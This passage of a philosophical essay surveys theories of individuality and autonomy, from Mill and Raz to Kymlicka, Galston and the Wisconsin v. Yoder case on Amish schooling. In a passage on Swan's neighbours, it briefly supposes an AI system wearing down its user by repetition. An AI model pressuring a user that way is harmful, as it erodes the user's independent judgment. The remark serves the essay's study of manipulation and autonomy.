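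James Bogen and Daniel Farrell, whose paper Ten discusses, try to reconcile them by treating happiness as the collection of everything desirable for its own sake. In their example, the pleasure of seeing a snow-capped mountain in moonlight may make a man want to climb it, but climbing can then be an end for him and not just a way to see the mountain again. Individuality could likewise become part of happiness for people who come to want it for itself.

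Ten objects that this does not tell anyone how to rank the things in the collection. Many people strongly want general conformity for its own sake. A utilitarian should count their desires by number and intensity, but Mill gave those desires no extra weight for being common or strong, and he prized individuality while complaining that hardly anyone wanted it. Ten concludes that Mill valued the development of human capacities in itself, not for the satisfaction it yields. Ten also considers whether this would justify stunting some people so that others could develop more. He answers that Mill's principle of liberty rules this out, because suppressing someone's individuality harms that person.

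Millgram's *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes* sets out a more utilitarian defence of liberty. Mill held that some pleasures are preferred to any amount of certain others by people who have experienced both. Millgram compares this to alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If liberty is a higher pleasure of this kind, or a condition of having such pleasures, no quantity of lesser pleasures can outweigh it, and Mill can defend it without abandoning utility. However, Millgram thinks this was not the argument Mill finally wanted, because individuality and originality play no part in it.

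Ten's reading fits the chapter best. Mill said that individuality brings human beings nearer to the best thing they can be, and remarked that he could end the argument there. He went on only for readers who needed more convincing. But a contented young man might reasonably ask why being the best thing he could be would be good for him. Mill's answers to that question, as distinct from his claims about human worth, are mostly about consequences, such as feelings that weaken and judgment that fails for lack of practice.

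### Experiments that go badly

Mill expected some experiments in living to be foolish. If a person's way of life harmed nobody else, Mill thought other people could find it distasteful or even contemptible, argue with the person about it and avoid their company, but should not punish them for it by law or organised disapproval.

Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, tests this rule on an imaginary small town where a man called John openly does something most of his neighbours think immoral. Some want to shout and bang pots outside his house, and others want to ostracise him until he stops. Mill would forbid both as coercion. He would permit the remaining neighbours to reason with John privately, or to keep away from him and advise their friends to do the same. But if enough people separately keep away, John ends up as isolated as if they had organised a boycott. He may also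 give in to the friendly arguments just to get some peace. Yet stopping the neighbours from arguing or staying away would restrict their individuality.

Swan's solution is that Mill should care whether people respect John's individuality, even if what they do happens to weaken it. A neighbour who gives John honest reasons respects him whether or not he changes his ways. If she uses what she knows about his motives to mislead him, she disrespects him even if he sees through her. This explains well what is wrong with manipulation, but it does little for John if he gives way to forty polite neighbours, none of whom meant to force him. The account would be even harder to apply to an AI system that wore down its user by repetition, since the system might have no intentions to judge.

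Mill has less to offer people whose experiments harm only themselves. He left them free to act "at their own risk and peril", but some people risk much more than others. A lawyer with savings can try nursing and return to the law, while a labourer who leaves his trade and fails may have nothing to return to. Mill even listed the spread of "easy circumstances" among the causes that were making people alike. He may have been right, but people with money to fall back on are also the most able to experiment.

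### Detachment from tradition

Mill's critics have often accused him of overlooking what people owe to tradition. R. P. Anschutz, whom Ten quotes, said that Mill substituted "bohemian nonsense for bourgeois nonsense" and ignored the part tradition plays in giving individuality any content. John Gray made a related charge, which carries extra weight because he had written one of the main modern defences of Mill. In a postscript to the second edition of *Mill on Liberty: A Defence* (1996), he turned against the doctrine he had reconstructed in the first. Gray argued that Mill's ideal assumes people can stand back from the practices that formed them and choose among ways of life as if from outside, when in fact they depend on inherited practices for the options themselves. For example, nobody can try life as a monk without a monastery, a rule and other monks who have kept it.

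Ten replies to Anschutz that Mill objected to accepting customs without thought, and would have objected equally to rejecting them without thought. Mill praised eccentricity because he believed the conformity of his time needed breaking. This clears Mill of the charge of despising tradition, but it doesn't answer Gray's point that people who assess one tradition must take their standards from somewhere.

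Mill's recovery suggests how much of the ideal can survive Gray's criticism. He judged Bentham's tradition without stepping outside every tradition, drawing on Wordsworth, Coleridge and Goethe and keeping the habits of analysis he had learned from his father. People can therefore examine the tradition they grew up in if they know something of another. But this makes them more dependent on others than the image of a tree growing by its own inward forces suggests, and it makes variety of situations more important than Mill's emphasis on original individuals implies.

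### Children and "backward" societies

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill limited his principle to adults in what he called a civilised community. He excluded children and young people who still need others to look after them. He also excluded whole societies that he considered backward, which he compared to children. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at improving them and succeeded. He wrote this after thirty-five years as an official of the East India Company, which had ruled much of India.

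The exclusion of children is easy to defend in outline. Mill thought that people should first learn what others have found out, and that interpreting it for themselves is the privilege of those who have reached "the maturity of [their] faculties". Still, children who never make choices will have had little practice at it when they come of age.

Mill justified the exclusion of whole societies with a claim about history. In the third chapter he wrote that custom ruled completely over "the whole East", and that China had been stationary for thousands of years and could improve further only through foreigners. He was wrong about China even in 1859, when the Taiping rebels controlled a large territory there. Their leaders had proclaimed common ownership of land and banned the binding of women's feet, a practice Mill used in the same chapter as an image of English conformity. The rebellion was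 violent and its founder claimed to be the brother of Christ, so it is hardly a model experiment in living, but the people behind it could imagine departing from custom.

The exclusion also conflicts with the muscle argument. If people develop judgment only by choosing, a despot who chooses for them deprives them of the practice they need to become ready for liberty, even if he sincerely wants to improve them.

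## Raz: making one's own life from worthwhile options

Mill had trouble explaining what a contented man misses if he lives by other people's good advice. Raz's explanation, in chapters 14 and 15 of *The Morality of Freedom*, is that in a society where careers, marriages and friendships all presuppose choice, nobody can do well without choosing. He did not claim this of every society, and he did not think that people must develop all their powers or keep revising their goals.

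### Being part author

For Raz, whether people are part authors of their lives depends on how they came to live as they do and what else they might have done. Suppose two women do the same job in the same hospital and like it equally well. One chose nursing after weighing it against other work open to her. The other's parents enrolled her in nursing school and kept her from considering anything else. Only the first woman did much to shape her working life.

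Raz thought an autonomous person is only part author of their life, since nobody chooses a native language or a childhood. He contrasted the autonomous life with a life of forced choices and with drifting, in which a person could choose but never does. His ideal also differs from Kant's moral autonomy, the ability to act on moral principles that apply to everyone. Toscano Méndez (2022), in *Autonomía personal y pluralismo de valores en el liberalismo de Joseph Raz*, gives the example of a prisoner who acts rightly for the right reasons, and so has moral autonomy, but has almost no say in what his life becomes.

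Raz also distinguished autonomy from self-realisation, by which he meant developing all of one's valuable capacities to the full. He thought an autonomous person may pursue self-realisation or reject it. A gifted mathematician who gives up research to run a bicycle shop wastes her best talent, and Humboldt would probably have counted this against her. Raz could regret the waste too, but on his account she may be as much the author of her life in the shop as she was at the university.

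### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

To live autonomously, a person needs appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The mental abilities are ordinary ones, such as competent reasoning, planning and some self-awareness. Raz said much more about options, and he used two imaginary cases to explain what makes them adequate.

In one case, a man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with just enough food and water to survive. He can decide whether to eat now or a little later, whether to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. In the other, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Escaping it takes all her strength and ingenuity, so she can never think about anything else.

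Neither the man nor the woman is autonomous, though both make choices all day. Nothing the man decides will affect what becomes of him, and more decisions of the same sort would not help. The woman's choices matter enormously, but she makes them all to stay alive. Raz concluded that people need options with lasting and pervasive consequences, such as whom to befriend and what career to follow, and also small ones, such as when to comb their hair. A person with only grave choices could not arrange any part of life simply as he liked.

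In Raz's examples, nobody put the man in the pit, and the animal that hounds the woman is not a person. People can therefore lose their autonomy without anyone interfering with them. The labourer who had no time to join a salon under Humboldt's minimal state is in a milder version of the hounded woman's position.

The man in the pit dislikes his life, but Wall changes the case to show that a person can be satisfied with his life and still have no control over it. He imagines someone with hardly any options who lives as he would have chosen to live, and who gets what he wants because he would have chosen it. Someone whose AI assistant correctly predicted his choices and arranged everything beforehand would be in much the same position. In another of Wall's cases, a man deliberates among several options, picks the one he thinks best, and later learns that it was the only one he had. He did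 what he would have done anyway, but he can reasonably feel that his choice lacked something.

Raz added a test of variety. A person's options must allow him, throughout his life, to exercise all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise, and also to decline to develop any of them. He mentioned drives to move around, exercise the body, stimulate the senses, engage the imagination and the affections, and occupy the mind. A town that offers only a hundred nearly identical factory jobs might fail this test, even if a town with far fewer but more varied occupations would pass.

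Wall thinks the test is too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish, a Christian community that avoids much modern technology, give their members physical work, affection and things to think about, but he takes it as obvious that the community does not support autonomy. He also objects that the listed drives are common to everyone, whereas people need options that suit their own natures. A child with a rare gift for mathematics could have plenty to think about in a village where nobody knew any algebra, but little chance to develop her gift. If the test has to account for such differences, we can ask only whether a society offers enough options to each particular person, not whether it offers enough in general.

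The objection about the Amish is the less serious of the two, because variety is only one of Raz's requirements. Burra describes another, that people must not have to make their choices just to protect the life they have. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist could refuse and might live quite well without the piano, but Raz held that the threat makes his options inadequate. Raz called whatever people need to continue the life they have started their "personal needs", and thought that a life dictated by these needs is not autonomous. The same threat would frighten a man who had never played the piano, but it would not endanger his main pursuit in life. What counts as an adequate range of options therefore depends partly on what people have already committed themselves to.

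### Independence as a relation between people

Two people can have the same options but differ in autonomy. A landslide might trap one person in a valley, while a neighbour traps another there by deliberately blocking the road. According to Burra, Raz held that deliberate interference always invades a person's autonomy, while natural obstacles need not. Coercion subjects one person's will to another's, and it can insult its victims by treating them as unable to run their own lives, even when they lose very little by it. Manipulation may not remove any options, but Raz thought it distorts how people reach decisions. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

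In a passage Penner quotes in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz called autonomy "in part a social ideal" because independence is one of the proper relations between people. David Enoch argues in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated. If he is right, nobody can tell whether a person is autonomous just by examining her mind and counting her options. A graduate may have only three job offers because the market is poor, or because her uncle persuaded every other employer to turn her down. Her options are the same in both cases, and she may never learn what her uncle did.

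Wall thinks most philosophers overstate the difference between options closed off by people and options closed off by circumstances. Suppose a stranger tells you that your car will probably be damaged if you park it in a certain place. You take this as a threat, then learn that he was warning you about building work overhead. It would be odd to conclude that your parking options were better than you thought. Wall accepts that an unjust threat removes some options and also makes the remaining ones less valuable, and that this loss of value is serious if the threat comes from a spouse or an employer. But he thinks the loss is vanishingly small if the threat comes from the government of a large modern society, whose dealings with its citizens are mostly impersonal.

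That seems right about an unjustified parking regulation but less convincing about a ban on one minority's form of worship, which its members would hardly see as comparable to bad weather. Raz explained the difference by saying that some choices acquire symbolic importance in a society, as the right to vote has in some countries, so that denying them to people shows contempt for them.

### Options that nobody can make alone

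Raz thought that many of the options people care about most depend on social practices. A person can design buildings for years without being an architect, because being an architect means belonging to a profession that other people recognise. Similarly, two people can live together without being married. Burra mentions the campaigns for gay marriage in places that already allowed civil unions, where couples had a legal status but not the option of marriage.

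These practices also give the options their meaning, which changes over time. Penner notes that people in some earlier societies could not have become neuroscientists or played tennis, and that marriage probably means something different to us than it did to our ancestors. So leaving people alone will not give them an adequate range of options, because no one can create a profession or an institution by himself. Raz considered the social conditions that sustain such options collective goods, and concluded that a right against coercion could never be enough to secure autonomy.

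This makes Raz less vulnerable than Mill to Gray's complaint that people cannot choose among ways of life from outside all the practices that formed them. Raz's autonomous people choose from inside a culture, and the lives they make are mostly combinations or variations of what they find there. Wall goes further, saying that radically unconventional plans, unless they are especially creative variations on familiar patterns, "threaten to be absurd or senseless". Mill would have objected, but even the eccentrics he wanted to protect could seldom start a new practice unless at least a few people understood what they were doing.

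### Prospering in a society built on choice

Raz claimed that people who live in an environment that supports autonomy have "no choice but to be autonomous", because they cannot prosper there in any other way. He reasoned that people do well by succeeding in worthwhile activities and relationships, and that social practices determine which of these they can have. In modern societies many of those practices presuppose choice, since workers expect to change trades and couples expect to have chosen each other. A man who lets his family pick his wife, in a town where everyone else marries for love, does not have the same kind of arranged marriage his great-grandfather had, because his neighbours, and probably his wife, will understand it differently.

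In a passage that Toscano Méndez discusses, Raz says that someone who values autonomy can consistently want to limit the spread of choice, or even reverse it in some relationships. People may base much of their lives on pursuits that involve less choice, such as being a parent, or change common practices so that they have fewer decisions to make. They still have to be autonomous to some degree, but the degree can vary a good deal.

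However, this argument makes autonomy seem worth having only because it is useful in certain societies. Toscano Méndez notes that this is difficult to square with Raz's view that autonomy is also an intrinsically valuable part of a good life. Both can be true, just as knowing a country's language is useful there and may also be part of what makes life there good. Raz accepted that the value of autonomy depends on social conditions. Thirty years after the book came out, he said he had wanted to avoid the hubris of modern people who treat valuable features of their own societies as tests that any decent society must pass. He therefore had no need to treat whole societies as children, as Mill did, but he also had less to say to someone who wonders whether a society built on choice is worth keeping.

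Toscano Méndez thinks that Raz could have drawn a better answer from his value pluralism, the view that there are many incompatible ways of life, each with its own virtues. A person who leads an excellent life of one kind cannot add the virtues of another kind without losing some that he has. A stronger version of the view adds that two such lives may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A life of scholarship and a life of political action might be like this. Reasons then do not settle which life to lead, so in any society the person has to settle it by choosing.

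This argument shows that somebody has to decide, but not that it must be the person whose life it is. If farming and weaving are both worthwhile and neither is better, a girl's parents could choose one for her or draw lots. They could not justify this with the common claim to know which trade is better. But anyone who thinks the girl should choose for herself still has to explain why it matters who decides.

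### Only in pursuit of the good

For Raz, a life can be autonomous and still be worthless. A swindler may have planned his career more carefully than most honest people plan theirs, but choosing it himself does not make it worthwhile. Raz wrote that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good", and that it requires only morally acceptable options. This lets him say which freedoms matter. A law against cruelty to animals removes an option, but not one that contributes to the value of autonomy.

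Raz extended the point to pursuits that are merely pointless. In an example Wall takes from him, a man wants to spend his time counting pebbles on a beach. Raz supposed the man must see something good in it. If the man is wrong, he wants to count pebbles only because he has a false belief about what is good in it, and getting what he wants is not in his interest.

Enoch thinks Raz goes too far in claiming that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options make no difference to its value. Wall accepts most of the first claim but also thinks that bad options can matter. For instance, he thinks deliberately turning down something worthless may add to a person's autonomy. His main example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Gauguin wrongs his family, and he will not be able to justify himself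 to them even if he paints masterpieces. But painting is a worthwhile pursuit, and he has given so much of himself to it that he could not live on his own terms without the chance to go. He therefore has an interest in having this immoral option, although nobody owes it to him.

Raz could answer that Gauguin needs the option of painting, which is acceptable, and not the option of deserting his family. But in Wall's example Gauguin cannot paint equally well at home, so anything that stopped him leaving would also stop him painting as he wanted to. The example therefore counts against the idea that bad options never matter, but not against the idea that autonomy adds value to a pursuit only if the pursuit has some good in it.

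### Keeping and leaving commitments

Mill wrote of choosing a "plan of life", but Raz did not think that an autonomous life needs a plan or any special unity. It can consist of unconnected pursuits, and he remarked that someone who often changes his tastes can be as autonomous as someone who keeps those of his adolescence. For Raz, authorship of a life depends on how the life comes about, not on how much it changes.

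Penner explains that, for Raz, choosing an option involves committing oneself to it, to an extent that depends on the option. A man who buys a cello and never practises has not really taken up the cello. Raz also compared decisions to promises, because both open up options by closing others. For example, writing a symphony takes months of connected work, so a composer who asked herself every morning whether to write one would never finish it.

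Enoch applies Raz's idea that commitments create new reasons to the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something merely because one has already put so much into it. If Raz is right, a person who refuses to abandon a half-finished book after six years need not be making that mistake. She may want those years to be the years in which she wrote the book, and they will be only if she finishes it.

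Raz thought that the longer and more deeply people are committed to their projects, the less able they are to abandon them and find substitutes. He added that even if a person could make such a change, denying him the chance to continue "is preventing him from having the life he has chosen". So choosing to give up an end is importantly different from having it taken away. The lawyer who gives up her practice to become a nurse is still making her own life. If a government had closed her profession, it would have kept her from the life she had chosen, even if she had then become an equally good and happy nurse.

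For Raz, autonomy adds nothing to a worthless pursuit, so it matters whether a pursuit is worthwhile and not just whether the person believes it is. People can be wrong about this, so they need to be able to question their ends, and they have a reason to give up any end that turns out to be worthless. But if law and nursing are both worthwhile and neither is better, a lawyer makes no mistake by staying in law or by leaving for nursing, apart from what she owes to her clients and to her own past commitments. So a person whose ends are all good may never have a reason to change them.

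### What a government may do

Raz's perfectionism follows from his view that people need a range of worthwhile options. These options depend on social practices that no individual can maintain alone, so governments have a duty to help maintain those practices. This requires officials to judge which options are worth supporting, so they cannot be neutral between ways of life. A government cannot make anyone autonomous, since people have to make their own choices, but it can recognise marriages, subsidise theatres and tax gambling.

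Humboldt would have objected to all three. Raz was closer to Mill, whose principle of liberty allows the law to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Raz (1986, ch. 15, "Freedom and Autonomy") argues that this principle is consistent with perfectionism as long as the state promotes good ways of life without coercion, mainly by maintaining the conditions for autonomy. He also counts failing to give people adequate options as harming them, so a government may collect taxes to provide those options. But it may not imprison a man for gambling at home, because prison would take away most of his good options along with the bad one.

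Raz's case against coercion is weaker for milder penalties. A small fine might stop the man gambling without changing anything else in his life, and on Raz's own view the lost option had no value. Raz could object that the fine insults the man, but Burra reports that Raz also held that coercion by an ideal liberal state, one truly committed to its citizens' autonomy, expresses no insult. Raz is left with the practical argument that real penalties usually restrict more than the worthless option and that real officials are often wrong about what is worthless. This is a good reason for caution, but Mill wanted an objection of principle.

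Raz based toleration on what he called competitive pluralism, in which people who have the virtues of one way of life tend to be impatient with those who have the virtues of another. An energetic organiser may find it hard to put up with a slow, thoughtful colleague, though both have qualities worth having. A society with many good options will therefore contain many people who think little of each other's choices, and Raz thought that autonomy gives them a reason to tolerate one another.

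Toscano Méndez reports that Raz later regretted borrowing the word "perfectionism" from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work set the terms of the debate about neutrality. Raz thought that calling him a perfectionist liberal showed only that he disagreed with Rawls about how to justify political principles.

### The best options, and the family farm

Raz asked whether people have an adequate range of options, but Wall thinks we should ask what range would be best for them. Suppose Henry already has enough options, but we could offer him another that would interest him. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to offer it, although the burden on others may outweigh that reason. More options are not always better, because some are so enticing that they lead people away from what they had decided to do, like the sirens' songs in Ulysses' story. The best range is therefore the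 one whose options are most worthwhile and mean the most to the person.

For someone with long-standing commitments, a particular option can matter more than any number of others. Wall's example is a man who has built his life around a family farm. When market pressures drive such farms out of business, he can still choose among many occupations, friendships and political parties. But he has lost what Wall calls a vital option, one he needs to go on living the life he has chosen. A translator whose work dries up as machine translation improves is in the same position, even if she retrains and finds a good job.

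Wall concludes that supporting autonomy has a conservative side, which conflicts with the "creative destruction" of markets and with readily welcoming new technology. But people also need to be able to discover new ways of living, and a government that preserved every existing occupation would stifle them. He suspects that no range of options in a modern society can be adequate for all its members.

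The farmer's interest in keeping his farm does not by itself give him a claim on other people's money. A society may reasonably decide that cheaper food matters more. But Wall insists that it should then admit that it put its economic interests ahead of the farmer's autonomy, and not take comfort in his having the same basic options as everyone else. Raz's theory gives a government a reason to keep the farm going and a reason to support the new occupations that would replace it. If both are worthwhile and neither is better, the government cannot decide which to pay for on their merits, and Wall offers no method for balancing the interests of the people affected.

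## Is the ability to revise enough, and can a good life do without it?

Raz left room for people who never change their ends, as long as they choose their lives from worthwhile options. Some other liberals care mainly that people are able to revise their ends, and do not think that using this ability makes a life better. Their critics doubt that liberals should expect even the ability of everyone, and think a good life can rest on attachments that a person never questions and perhaps could not give up.

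### Insurance against mistakes

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), Rawls derived the main political freedoms from two abilities that he attributed to all citizens. One is a sense of justice. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, a view of which ends are worth pursuing. *What Are Basic Liberties?*, a paper on how Rawls drew up his list of freedoms, quotes him as saying that people use this second ability in "forming, revising, and rationally pursuing" such a conception over a whole life.

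Rawls thought that people need liberty of conscience partly because nobody can be sure that their present way of life is best for them, so they must be free to make mistakes and correct them. But he did not criticise people who take their beliefs on faith or are content to follow custom. He was asking what institutions should protect, and he did not think a just society should judge its citizens by how thoroughly they had examined their lives.

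Buchanan (1975), in *Revisability and Rational Choice*, had already used the possibility of revision to defend Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own ends. He assumed they would want liberty, opportunity and income, because these are useful for almost any ends. Critics objected that these goods suit some ways of life better than others, and a hermit, for example, may have little use for them. Buchanan argued that people need liberty to form a conception of the good using good information, and also to revise it. So even the hermit has a reason to want liberty, because he may come to think he was wrong to withdraw from the world.

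Buchanan pointed out that this argument, unlike Mill's, does not assume that people are pursuing happiness, or even their own good. A woman who has devoted herself to saving a forest can also discover that she was wrong about what was worth saving. The argument gives her and the hermit a reason to want the ability to change course, but no reason to use it.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka developed this idea in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989). He started from the claim that people want to lead a life that really is good, not just one they currently believe is good. They know these can differ, because people sometimes realise that they have spent years on something trivial. Someone who realises this may have got everything he set out to get, but he regrets having wanted it. Kymlicka concluded that people must be free to question their beliefs about what is worth doing and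 have the information and examples they need to do so.

Kymlicka also held that a life goes better only if the person leads it "from the inside", according to values she accepts herself. Prayer may be valuable, but a government that forces an atheist to go to church does not improve his life. So if people are wrong about what matters, others can help by giving them reasons to change their minds, but not by imposing a different way of life on them. This seems too strong for some goods, since a boy who hates his lessons still benefits from learning to read. Kymlicka could reply that reading is useful in almost any life the boy might later endorse, while prayer has value only within a life of faith.

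Kymlicka rejected the idea that people live better the more they choose. Nobody thinks that a man who has married twenty times has a more valuable life than one who never had reason to question his first marriage. For Kymlicka, people need the ability to revise their ends only because they can be wrong about what matters. The ability is something like fire insurance, which people buy because their house might burn down, without being disappointed if it doesn't.

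But if Mill was right that judgment weakens without use, someone who has never questioned anything may be unable to do so when it matters. People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it, and a person who is mistaken about what is worth doing may feel comfortable. So even if only the ability to revise matters, people still need to do some questioning, or at least know others who live differently, though the questioning need not end in a change.

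### Unexamined lives

The American political theorist William Galston thinks liberals should not organise their politics around self-examination. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), an article that became a chapter of his book *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he contrasted a liberalism of autonomy, which he traced to the Enlightenment, with a liberalism of diversity, which he traced to the Reformation and the need for people of different faiths to live together. He chose the liberalism of diversity, and wrote that a liberal state has to protect a sphere in which individuals and groups can live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. He argued that a state that promotes critical self-examination as an ideal for everyone takes sides against people who live by faith or tradition, and so reduces the variety it claims to welcome.

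Like Raz, Galston is a value pluralist. In *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of the book, Green notes that Galston denies any complete ranking of values. *After Autonomy*, a review from 2002, adds that for Galston no single way of life is the one worth choosing, not even one devoted to autonomous choice. Toscano Méndez had used pluralism to argue for autonomy, but Galston can answer that choosing for oneself is only one good among many, and that some people reasonably give it up for other goods.

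In *Liberal Purposes* (1991), Galston defended "the right to live unexamined as well as examined lives". He thought children in modern liberal societies were in more danger of believing nothing deeply than of believing something too deeply. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, he counts parents and religious institutions as sources of authority alongside the state.

The variety that Galston protects is mostly variety between groups. A country could contain a hundred very different closed communities, and every child might still see only one way of life. Humboldt and Mill wanted each person to encounter variety. *After Autonomy* objects that Galston nearly ignores the forces in liberal societies that undermine such communities. A government can leave a religious village alone while advertising and entertainment reach its children anyway.

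In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel argued that Rawls pictured the person who revises her ends as a self that stands behind them and selects them. Sandel thought that some attachments, such as those to a family or a people, partly make up who a person is, and that she discovers them by reflecting on herself rather than choosing them as she might choose a career. He wrote that someone incapable of such attachments would be "wholly without character, without moral depth". His objection goes further than Gray's, which was that Mill's choosers need a tradition to supply their options, because Sandel thought a tradition also partly makes the choosers who they are.

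The lawyer looking after her dying parent never adopted being a daughter as a project, and if she stopped each month to consider whether it was still worthwhile, something would already have gone wrong. Some good things are available only to people who do not keep reconsidering them. If a couple decided again on every anniversary whether to stay married, they might stay together for fifty years and still never be able to rely on each other in a bad month. Raz saw that commitments give people reasons to continue, but part of the value of these relationships comes from not weighing those reasons.

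Kymlicka could accept nearly all of this, since he thought commitments are the things we do not question every day. But not questioning a marriage is different from being unable to question it. A wife who never thinks of leaving can usually still consider it if her husband becomes violent, and this ability does not reduce the couple's trust. So a defender of settled lives has to explain what being unable to reconsider would add. The defender's best example may be a monk's vow, since the monk takes it in order to stop deliberating. Even he presumably wants the vow to hold through boredom and low spirits, but not if he discovers that his abbot is a fraud.

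### Two more years of school

In the late 1960s, Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. A Green County court fined three fathers five dollars each for keeping children of fourteen and fifteen at home after the eighth grade. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller were Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy belonged to a related Mennonite church. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) records that they accepted basic schooling, which children needed to read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders, but objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success, and took children away from the community when they should be learning its work and preparing for adult baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States.

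The Court decided in favour of the fathers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would do little to prepare children for Amish life, and that the Amish had supported themselves in the country for more than two centuries. Wisconsin had argued that some children would leave and be badly equipped for life outside. Burger called this "highly speculative" and thought that people with Amish habits of work would find jobs. He thought Wisconsin's case also rested on the worry that parents might deprive their children of an intelligent choice between Amish life and the outside world. He answered that one could say the same of any church school, and that a state that tried to save children from their parents in this way would itself largely determine the children's religious future.

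Galston defended the decision, and his own view is close to Burger's last point. But Burger mostly asked whether people who left would become a burden on society, which doesn't address the concern of someone who values the ability to revise. A young woman might easily find work outside and still never have learned enough about other lives to judge whether she wanted to stay in her own.

Justice White, who joined the majority, took this concern more seriously. He wrote that a state may prepare children for the lives they might later choose, and that some Amish children might want to be ballet dancers or nuclear physicists. He found the question close, but sided with the parents because the children had already had eight years of schooling and Wisconsin had not shown that they would be unable to learn academic subjects later.

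Burger said there was no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, but White thought the record showed that many young people left. Justice Douglas cited a loss of 30 per cent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. If those figures are right, many Amish children need preparation for another life, but many people were also able to leave despite their Amish upbringing. The figures don't measure how many of those who stayed had seriously considered leaving.

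Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the children's views should count. Frieda Yoder, who was fifteen, had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed with the majority about her father. Nobody had asked the other two children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, and he wanted new hearings to find out what they thought. He warned that a child kept out of high school would be "forever barred" from the diversity of the modern world, and that the child's "entire life may be stunted and deformed".

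Buss's *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* takes up Douglas's challenge to the Court's focus on parents. Douglas's proposal respects what children want at fifteen, but that is different from protecting their ability to judge what they want. Frieda's beliefs came from the upbringing whose effects were in dispute. If high school is valuable because it lets young people compare ways of life, Frieda had as much reason to attend as a child who longed to go. If her sincere refusal is enough to exempt her, it is hard to see why the school-leaving age should bind any other fifteen-year-old who has thought about it and wants to leave.

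The opinions also bear on Sandel's claim about attachments. Burger wrote that the Amish would have had no such protection if they had rejected modern life for the same reasons as Thoreau at Walden Pond, because Thoreau's choice was "philosophical and personal rather than religious". On this view, the law should give more weight to an obligation people find themselves under than to a way of life they have chosen. Douglas objected that the Court had earlier exempted men from military service for convictions that played the same part in their lives as God plays in a believer's. His standard depends on how deeply a conviction is held, and would protect a settled way of life that had nothing to do with religion.

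In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls suggested that a state should ask fairly little of the education of children in sects that withdraw from the modern world. The children should learn their constitutional rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime, so that they do not remain as adults out of ignorance or fear. They could learn that before the ninth grade. But a person can know she is legally free to leave and still know nothing about the lives she could lead instead.

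### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the Amish case in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that adults must keep some of children's rights "in trust" until the children are old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a public pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to do so. In the same way, he thought, parents can violate a child's future right to choose a career or a religion by closing off the options too early.

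Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, reports that Feinberg sided with White rather than Douglas, even though Feinberg wrote that education should send children into the world with as many opportunities as possible. Feinberg thought that two years of school made little difference to the children's interests but might be crucial to the survival of the Amish. Bandman considers this inconsistent, and doubts that many people who stop at the eighth grade later finish high school. He argues that children have a wider right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom, and that this right should have prevailed over the parents' wishes.

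To support this, Bandman imagines a wise friend who overrules the parents and sends Barbara to high school, and suggests that Barbara and her parents might one day be grateful. But if Barbara stays on the farm, she may at forty be just as grateful that nobody overruled her parents. Either way, she would be judging her upbringing by values it helped to give her, which is the same difficulty that Paul's argument raises for experiments in living.

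Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), argues that Feinberg did not establish the right. In the example of the baby, the attacker violates the baby's existing right not to be injured, so the example cannot show that she also has a right to future options. An adult's right to make a choice also doesn't imply that nobody may make it for her while she is a child. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she may use it even if he would refuse tomorrow. A small child has not yet decided anything that others could respect.

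Millum also thinks the right would demand far too much. Feinberg derived it from the rights of adults, which protect an enormous number of choices without marking some as more important. In one of Millum's cases, a sect admits only people it baptised as infants. A father called Graeme declines its offer to baptise his baby daughter. He has permanently closed an option she would have had the right to take as an adult, but he has hardly wronged her.

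Millum finds it much more plausible that children are owed a reasonable range of skills and options. But then we need some other argument to settle which skills and options, and the idea of an open future adds nothing. In the abstract of *No right to an open future*, he similarly holds that any sound claims people base on this right actually rest on the child's interests or on other rights.

Kymlicka's argument could supply part of what is missing. If people need to be able to find out that they are wrong about how to live, a child's education should give her the means to judge her way of life and to leave it, but it doesn't have to keep every career open. On this account, it matters less whether Barbara could still have become an oceanographer than whether she knew enough about life outside to compare it with her own. Two more years of high school are one way to teach her that, and an Amish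 vocational school with some lessons about the wider society might be another. Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer proposed an arrangement like Pennsylvania's, under which Amish teenagers attended such a school for three hours a week, but the state superintendent rejected it.

Millum also considers parents who leave their child's options open but influence what she will want. He thinks the right to an open future has no bearing on this, since adults have no right that others never change their preferences. It would be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent so that he stopped wanting whisky, but not to tell him that heavy drinking increases the risk of cancer. The hypnosis is wrong because of the method, not the change. In the same way, parents who brainwash a child wrong her by damaging her ability to think for herself, whatever they bring her to want.

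### Being able to leave

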